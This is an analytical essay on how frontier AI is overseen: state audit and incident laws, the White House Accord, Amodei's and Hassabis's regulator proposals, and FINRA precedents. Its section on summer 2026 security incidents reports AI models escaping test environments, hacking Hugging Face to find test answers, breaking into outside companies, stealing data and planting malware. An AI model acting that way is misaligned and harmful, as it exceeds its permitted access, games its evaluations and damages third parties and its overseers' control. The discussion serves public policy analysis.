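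Private groups with good access can correct a company's published account, but they too need the company's consent to get that access. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. Examples that Anthropic showed METR but withheld from the public led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

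Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company. Their access is broader, like an employee's, so they may see a problem before managers have decided whether to disclose it. In autumn 2026, Amodei proposed that all frontier companies adopt the practice, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for the others. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The evaluators need the company's invitation, whereas FAA inspectors have a legal right to enter a Boeing factory.

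Illinois will be the first state to require outside inspection. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, though the company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act guarantees state officials only a redacted copy too.

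The auditor judges whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not have to determine whether any particular model is safe, so a company with a lax framework could pass by following it carefully. The company also chooses its own auditor, whereas the FAA has to approve each Boeing employee who makes certification decisions on the agency's behalf.

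California has tried to improve the supply of auditors. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but those companies must not control them. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on the register may sell or conduct audits needed for compliance with state law. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that legislators weakened one safeguard before passing the bill. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one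 during the audit.

SB 813 does not require developers to use a verification organisation, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A company might still want an audit for legal protection, because a court hearing a claim for harm can treat it as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while a software trade association opposed them for adding Californian rules before national and international standards had settled. For now, California is preparing to vet auditors, while Illinois will require frontier companies to be audited but will not vet the auditors.

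### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

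1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

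The accord arranges risk controls in layers, much as banks do, but bank supervisors can punish a bank that neglects its controls. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord's last layer also depends on directors being able to enforce their decisions, which OpenAI's board could not do in November 2023.

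The signatories disagreed about what the accord was for. Amodei calls it only "a start", while Sacks presents it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text allows both readings, since it says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. It also commits the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices.

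### How the public learned of the summer's security incidents

The accord's clause on models breaking into other systems responded to real events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, one already public and another still in testing, had escaped from a sealed test environment. According to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), the models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test they were taking. Staff at both companies noticed the activity.

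Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data from one company and planted malicious software at another, and nobody detected it at the time. Meta disclosed a testing incident by early August. By the end of September, Mascellino counted four cases at Anthropic.

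The public learned all this because the companies chose to publish it. Freedman and Hadfield, writing in support of a federal bill to create outside verifiers, argue that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed what happened or required disclosure. They do not mention that a hacked company, such as Hugging Face, can also disclose an incident itself. But the Anthropic case strongly supports their argument, because Anthropic found the break-ins only after a competitor's announcement prompted it to look.

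On the day of the White House signing, Basu notes, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Disclosure of these warnings depended on a newspaper finding people willing to talk, whereas after an air accident the NTSB would look for such warnings and publish what it found.

SB 53 was in force throughout the summer, but it may not have required a report on any of these incidents. It defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways:

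- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

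The published accounts mention no deaths or injuries and no damage approaching $1 billion. That leaves the last definition, which would apply only if the models deceived their developers rather than simply breaking through a barrier. The companies would judge this first. Illinois uses the same four definitions, so its shorter deadline would make no difference to an incident that falls outside them. The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, including serious harm to property without a billion-dollar minimum.

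Aviation relies on reports of near misses, whereas the state laws mainly require reports after someone has been hurt. The one exception requires evidence of deception, which a developer may not have.

Even a reportable incident might not become public. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from disclosure under their public-records rules and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, 2028 and 2029 respectively. Confidentiality can encourage candour, but NASA still shares pilots' individual reports in anonymous form. An engineer at a rival AI company would learn much less from an annual total than from individual reports.

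Employees who report dangers are another possible check. California and Illinois forbid companies from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger, while Morrison Foerster notes that New York's Act has no such protection. California's law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company. It would not protect someone who went public on social media, as Jacob Coxon did.

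No public body is responsible for finding out why a frontier model caused an incident and publishing the answer. Police can investigate computer break-ins, but they look for an offender, and a criminal case is a poor way to find out why a test environment failed. The European Commission comes closest because it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but it also enforces the rules, so it lacks the NTSB's independence.

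### Withdrawing a model, and acting across borders

The FAA can ground a type of aircraft, but none of the three state laws lets officials order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. New York and Illinois will forbid large developers to operate in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

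The European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. It has no such power outside the EU. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off faster than airlines can ground a fleet, but if it has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and no order to the company can retrieve them all.

International agreements are weaker still. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google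 and Meta did not sign it. In September the White House took steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help the two governments in an emergency, but it would not give them a shared standard like ICAO's rules for aircraft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that international meetings on AI have moved away from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

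### Why the gap exists

AI develops faster than legislatures usually act. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the resulting "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The report presents SB 53 as a way to make companies produce evidence that later laws can build on. Even this modest approach takes time. The first compulsory audits in Illinois will come at least 18 months after the governor signed the law, and will probably examine models that did not exist when he signed it.

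Regulators also have no scale like the FAA's classes of failure for rating the chance that a model will escape control or help someone build a weapon, and tests of models have limits. An official who refused to approve a model would struggle to name an agreed standard that it had failed.

Most of the people who could write such a standard work for the companies. In their report, Ziosi and colleagues give this as a reason for letting the companies design their own risk management and having government verify it. One of the report's own writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, though another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Freedman and Hadfield are more optimistic. They argue that METR, other specialist evaluators, cybersecurity firms and large auditors already have much of the necessary expertise but lack a system that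 requires and pays for their work.

Speed, poor measures and scarce expertise are good explanations for why nobody certifies frontier models, but the lack of a body to investigate AI incidents has more to do with politics. Investigators need access to records and witnesses, and they can learn a great deal without an agreed failure rate. The US government began investigating air crashes under the 1926 Act, 56 years before the FAA adopted the one-in-a-billion limit.

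The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws as a burden on the industry. An executive order in December 2025 sought to limit them through lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would override state rules. Two earlier attempts to override them had failed in Congress, according to Hayden (2026) in *Patchwork or Consensus?*. The states have therefore kept their laws, but Congress could still replace them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Illinois will let companies follow a federal regime instead of the state's own, but only if the federal regime includes independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster.

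Rivalry with China makes federal politicians even more reluctant to slow the companies down. According to Basu, Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Amodei, who wants to slow the development of the most advanced models, shares the concern about China and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This argument has some force against a regulator that could hold back a model for months while a Chinese competitor caught up, but it is much weaker against a duty to report near misses confidentially or against investigations after incidents, since neither would delay a release by much.

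## The case for a public regulator that can stop a release

Supporters of a public regulator argue that AI company governance gets more public attention than aviation safety because no authority can block the release of a frontier model. Passengers can ignore rudder design because an authority that could have refused the aircraft a certificate has already checked it. Without such an authority for AI, journalists, activists and the companies' own staff try to do the checking, and their disputes become news. Supporters therefore want the state to create one. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, argue that many Americans do not trust AI and that only swift action by Congress can restore their trust.

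Competition between AI companies is another argument for such a regulator, and it would hold even if the public stayed alarmed. A company that skips a precaution saves time and money, which puts pressure on careful rivals to skip it too. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* calls this a "race to the bottom" and proposes enforceable safety standards that apply to every company. A company would then not fall behind its rivals by taking a required precaution, because they would have to take it too.

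### Amodei's proposals of June and November 2026

Anthropic at first supported disclosure laws such as SB 53 rather than a regulator that could stop a release. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company expected serious dangers as early as 2023 but could not tell what form they would take. It feared that a detailed law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. Amodei changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier AI could threaten the security of banks and infrastructure. He now wants a regulator modeled on the FAA, and compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated.

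His June proposal has these main parts:

- Companies must submit every model above a set threshold of computing power to testing by a qualified outside body.
- The testers assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.
- The testers may work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
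- The government can block a release, or reverse one, if the assessment points to an unacceptable risk.
- This power covers only the four risks, and the law must guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The last restriction, which limits officials to four risks, makes political abuse harder to disguise. If officials could block a model for any reason, they could threaten a company whose politics they disliked or stop a model because of the opinions it expresses. The restriction would not by itself settle how much control a president has over the agency.

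The proposal is weaker than aviation certification in one respect. An airliner stays on the ground until the FAA approves it, even if the agency is slow. Amodei would make testing compulsory, but he describes a regulator that can block dangerous models without having to approve safe ones. Unless the law also required companies to wait for a decision, they could release models that a slow or timid agency had failed to act on.

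By the end of November, Amodei wanted controls that begin well before release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the second of Amodei's "pacing" essays, sets out what his five principles would require of companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government or licensed outside testers examine the models, with power to block internal training as well as release.
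3. Embedded evaluators work inside each company, as some bank supervisors do inside banks.
4. Companies wait for a set period before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The newest idea is a compulsory waiting period, which sets a minimum interval between model generations. If each model helps to build its successor, the time between generations could shrink until nobody can examine one before the next arrives. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself. The company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

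Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. If a company led by three months and its rivals did not wait, a 90-day pause could erase its lead. Competition could therefore explain the gap between what Amodei recommends and what Anthropic does, but the suspicion that Anthropic will accept only precautions that require little sacrifice fits equally well. A law that bound all its rivals would help to show which explanation is right.

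### The bill leaked in October

Between the two essays, on 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the bill represented the proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June. The bill was much narrower than those proposals in several respects.

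| | June essay | Bill leaked in October | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and can certify themselves | Government or licensed outside testers, with embedded evaluators as well |
| What the law could stop | Release | Release or use | Release, and training inside the company |
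| Grounds for stopping it | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Among others, capability gains without matching gains in safety |
| AI that improves AI | One of the four tested risks | Some provisions on automated research | A waiting period between models |

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft bill would not let the government block a model on its own authority. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

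Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains why such a case would be hard to win. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft contains no instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

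Under Anthropic's draft, a suspect model could stay on sale during a legal dispute, whereas the FAA can ground aircraft immediately and anyone who objects can challenge the order in court afterwards. It grounded Boeing aircraft the day after the panel blew out over Oregon. The FAA can also refuse to certify a design that fails a published requirement, without having to show that a crash is imminent.

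Hashim compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Both bills rely on outside evaluators, but Anthropic's includes no licensing or standards for them and does not let the Commerce Department add any. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. But Hashim finds Anthropic's draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and automated research.

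Fear of political misuse can explain some of these choices. A president can direct a department more easily than a court, and Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". But a judge could give the same protection by reviewing an order soon after the government issued it. Fear of misuse also does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves, which makes the assessment less reliable whoever is in power.

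The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. By the end of November Amodei wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with AI legislation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage on liability and strongly supports it. In early December Amodei conceded that the draft had overridden too much state law and that Anthropic should not have presented it as a seemingly complete bill. He promised that Anthropic would support all five of his November principles, according to a translation of his statement by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？*, 2026).

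### Other designs for a regulator

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses both the construction and the operation of American nuclear reactors. An AI agency closely modelled on it would require a licence before training. Opponents of new regulation regard the commission's record as a warning. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican leader in the Senate, has proposed a federal office for AI. Its authority to give orders would matter more than its name, because an office could be anything from a group of advisers to a body with legal powers. The support of senior Republicans is important because Democrats would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto.

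Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, called AI licensing impractical and anti-competitive in *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), a response to Sam Altman and other developers who had asked for a licensing agency. He proposed a dedicated regulator that would instead develop and enforce standards for how companies build and operate AI. In an interview with Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024), *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, he argued that this would probably take a new agency because existing ones lack the necessary culture, structure and staff. By September 2026 the companies were discussing common rules among themselves, and Wheeler argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that such efforts would not be enough to direct companies' decisions towards the public interest.

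Wheeler's design would not make every developer wait for permission, which would suit small firms. But a regulator that enforces standards without approving models would usually act after release, which is too late for a model whose weights are public.

### Rules that incumbents can already pass

Amodei's proposals raise the suspicion that Anthropic wants the law to require what it already does, which would burden its competitors more. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted in June that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture.

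Karpf (2026) makes the charge in detail in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He grants that Amodei is sincere, but thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei will revise them when they get in the company's way. Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, and Karpf replies that banks tolerate supervisors only because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf also sees a problem with pay, because he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if the industry pays evaluators that much, they depend on it, and if they earn a fifth as much for similar work, many will eventually apply for a job at the company they are checking.

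Karpf was responding to the September essay, in which Anthropic let evaluators in voluntarily. The November principles would make evaluators compulsory, which answers his objection about legal force but not the one about pay. He also accuses Amodei of trusting the industry to regulate itself. That no longer describes Amodei's stated position. In November he warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

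A company's interest in a rule is a reason to examine it closely, but does not make it a bad rule. American aviation companies asked for their first federal safety rules out of commercial interest, and passengers benefited too. It is more useful to ask whom a rule would burden. Amodei's proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up that makes a small model, or builds a product on someone else's large one, would escape most of the burden. The rules would also burden Anthropic, because a compulsory 60-day wait would be more than four times as long as its present one.

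The leaked bill is better evidence for the critics. Its most criticised provisions would have made the regulator weak towards everyone, including Anthropic, whereas incumbents are usually accused of using strict rules to shut out rivals. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic feared a government that enforced rules against it more than one that could not enforce them against anybody. If he is right, legislators should worry less about Anthropic's general principles than about the exceptions and procedures in any text it gives them. They can use its technical knowledge and still write the provisions on blocking a model themselves.

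### Boards and charters before there is a law

Some supporters of regulation think that the attention to company boards, charters and safety frameworks is misplaced. Training a frontier model costs so much that only very large investors and computing companies can pay for it, and they expect a return. If a company repeatedly put caution before profit, its backers could move their money and computing power to a competitor, and its researchers could follow. They argue that an unusual corporate structure therefore survives only until it becomes expensive. OpenAI's board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back as chief executive within five days. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in 2026, when AI development was much closer to the dangers those commitments were meant to address.

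These critics also think attention to company governance does harm. An impressive charter can lead legislators to think a company already has the matter under control. A law based on the companies' own frameworks will tend to contain only measures the companies were willing to propose. The critics would rather treat AI companies' policy teams as ordinary corporate lobbyists and put the effort into legislation, because a company cannot repeal a law that becomes inconvenient.

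A company's charter can guarantee little, but that is not a reason to stop watching the companies. Until a law exists, only the companies decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to train or release in the United States. Anthropic decided on its own to wait 14 days, to postpone its next model and to hold back general releases until it had better filters against misuse. Outsiders who ignored such decisions would not know when the company reversed them, and they would know less about what a law should require.

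Commercial pressure does not always prevail immediately, either. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. One morning of trading is weak evidence, and investors may simply have expected the delay to cost little. Still, if the strongest version of the argument were right, investors would have pulled their money out immediately, and they did not.

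Company governance would still matter somewhat even under a strong regulator. An AI regulator would probably depend on company staff for many of its findings, as the FAA does at Boeing, so it would need to know whether managers listened to those staff.

### Comparisons with pathogens and nuclear material

Some critics consider aviation much too mild a comparison. Investigators learned a great deal from wreckage, including that of the 737s with faulty rudders, and the industry, its regulator and almost all its passengers survived to benefit from the lessons. The worst AI failure might leave no such opportunity, if a system escaped human control and could not be shut down, or if someone used a model to make a weapon that caused a global pandemic. No investigation could repair that damage, so the controls would have to work the first time.

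If AI models are comparable to pathogens, control should also begin before a company seeks to release them. A prototype airliner in a hangar endangers hardly anyone, so aviation authorities can concentrate on the period before it carries passengers. But a virus can escape from a laboratory, and thieves can misuse nuclear material that was never part of a product, so governments control who may hold these things at all. The security incidents of summer 2026 give this argument some support, because one of the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment had not yet reached the public. A regulator with power only over releases would have had no decision to make about it.

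A licence to develop frontier models would apply the same principle to AI. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, drafted a law of this kind in 2024. According to *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, it would have set up a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with permits, hardware monitoring and emergency powers. Some later proposals would build enforcement into the chips, which would stop after a licensed amount of computation unless the authority renewed its permission.

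In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a moratorium on new data centres, which would slow AI development by limiting the supply of computing power. Officials would not have to judge whether a particular model is safe, which is an advantage if tests cannot yet support such judgements. But a moratorium would also limit computing power for hospitals, banks and ordinary software, which use the same data centres.

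The comparisons are imperfect because officials can list dangerous pathogens and weigh plutonium, but they have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. The computing power used in training is easy to count but only roughly indicates danger. AI also has far more everyday uses than either pathogens or plutonium, so stopping its development would mean giving up more benefits. People will disagree about whether to accept that loss, depending on how likely they think an irreversible catastrophe is. Aviation's accident statistics cannot settle the disagreement, because they record failures that the industry survived.

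Amodei accepts part of this case. In his June essay he wrote that the most powerful systems might, "perhaps relatively soon", resemble weapons-usable nuclear material, and that they would then threaten humanity as a whole. He thought governments might then need much more aggressive measures, but he did not want to write them into law yet because the dangers were still too unclear for anyone to design good rules. In November he again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

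Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needed to stop, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once self-improvement takes off, there would be six more generations of Claude before AI reaches the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone would add about 12 to 18 months, a much more serious delay but still not a halt.

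Häggström and Amodei disagree most about whether anyone would recognise the nuclear stage in time to legislate for it. Amodei's own record gives reason to doubt that anyone would. In June he wrote that even the early steps then under way were at least a year behind the technology, and his proposal focused on releases. Less than six months later he was urging Congress to provide for pauses in training as well, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

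## The case for an inspector run by the industry

Amodei wants a law that would let the government block a dangerous model. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would start with an inspector that the AI companies pay for, under light federal supervision. He and his supporters agree that outsiders should test frontier models, but they doubt that an ordinary government agency could do it well.

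One argument for an industry-run inspector is that a government agency has few people to hire if it cannot match the labs' pay and distrusts their former staff. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2026) questions whether a researcher earning $1.5 million would take a government job at $150,000, and notes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has lost much of its technical staff. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the centre's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic.

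Supporters also think the state is too slow. The FAA took 25 years to address the NTSB's rudder recommendations in its design rules, while frontier AI companies release new models every few months. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, who co-chairs a White House task force on AI, argues that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately. Other industries, including stockbroking and accounting, have built their own checks with the state in a secondary role, and supporters think AI could do the same.

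### Hassabis's framework

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and members of the open-source community, who publish their models for anyone to use. The body would choose benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and any model that scored highly enough would count as "frontier-class", whatever its country of origin. Models below the threshold, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

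A company with a frontier model would submit it to the inspector up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether it tried to get around its safeguards and whether it showed signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security was at stake. The inspector would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. It would write the first tests with the companies, then develop its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train a model to pass them.

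Developers would submit their models for testing voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis's framework would then be stricter than Amodei's June proposal, which would not make models wait for approval. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

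The phrase "up to 30 days" is loose. Kahn takes it to mean a review period of at least 30 days, but it would also allow a company to submit its model two days before release. Hassabis also does not say when testing would change from voluntary to compulsory, or who would decide. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs research at the safety non-profit LawZero, told reporters that he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted a precise plan for making the tests mandatory.

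Support for the framework was unusually broad. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and both Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who generally opposes anything like a licensing regime, thought it better than direct government regulation. The supporters may agree less than they appear to, because people who want compulsory tests and people who hope tests never become compulsory can both support a voluntary start.

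### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses the people who work in them, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Members' fees pay for it, but federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join. Its examiners inspect the firms, more often where they see more risk. It can fine a firm, bar an individual from the industry, or expel a firm, which usually puts the firm out of business.

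"Self-regulation" is a slightly misleading name for FINRA's role. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, inspects FINRA, must approve most changes to its rules, and hears appeals from firms and brokers that FINRA has punished. FINRA's own rules require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from inside it, and brokers cannot avoid FINRA by leaving it.

FINRA's critics still think it is too lenient. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, who once ran its enforcement department, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that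 it thought deserved the label, though it advises law firms in securities cases, and these clients may benefit from such findings.

An inspector run by the AI industry would also have the weakness of depending heavily on each member. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending almost any of them. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. If five of them joined voluntarily and paid equal shares, one angry member could remove a fifth of the budget by leaving.

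### The Treasury's plan and the companies' own

The Trump administration became interested in such a body after trying to control models directly. In mid-June 2026, the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models, three days after their launch. Anthropic had to withdraw both models entirely, according to Wilf-Townsend (2026) in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*. The Commerce Department used export controls to do what no American AI safety law allows, and by Anthropic's account did not explain the security concern in detail. OpenAI also made major changes to a model at the government's request, according to 杨 in *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Both companies thought the interventions were out of proportion to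 the risk.

Three days after Hassabis published his framework, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an industry-funded body under the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that it had stalled by late August. Bloomberg had placed the body under the SEC, but Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in September that it would report to a Treasury official (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*).

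*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies hoped to launch their own body by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but gave up on it when the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

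| | FINRA | Hassabis's framework | Treasury plan | Companies' Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal supervisor | SEC | Yes, but Hassabis does not name an agency | SEC in July reports, a Treasury official according to Gadinis | None |
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary, later a condition of release in the US | Undecided in July | Voluntary |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None at first, later exclusion from the US market | Undecided in July | Not announced |

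On 29 September the White House announced its voluntary accord with the companies, and the new task force took over the administration's scattered work on AI. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon were wary of slowing the companies down. The task force has 120 days, which would end in late January 2027 if counted from the announcement. As of early December, the Treasury's plan therefore appears to be on hold, though the administration could still revive it.

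A compulsory version would almost certainly need an act of Congress. The SEC has explicit legal power to delegate work to self-regulatory bodies, but only for the securities business, which has little to do with testing how well an AI model answers questions about viruses.

### Precedents in accounting and aviation

Gadinis prefers a different precedent from finance. He argues that AI companies already have much of the internal oversight they need. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of its AI since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He thinks the industry lacks a common written standard and independent auditors to check each company against it.

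International accounting standards began in much the same way. In 1973 the accounting profession's organisations set up a committee in London to write them, and for about 25 years it was, in Gadinis's word, "a club". Then the SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments, but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards. The United States does not, but its own accounting board has a similar design.

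This is good evidence that an industry club can become a respected independent body, but weaker evidence that an industry will make the change by itself. The accountants took 28 years and moved only when a regulator refused to accept their work. An AI body would need similar pressure much sooner.

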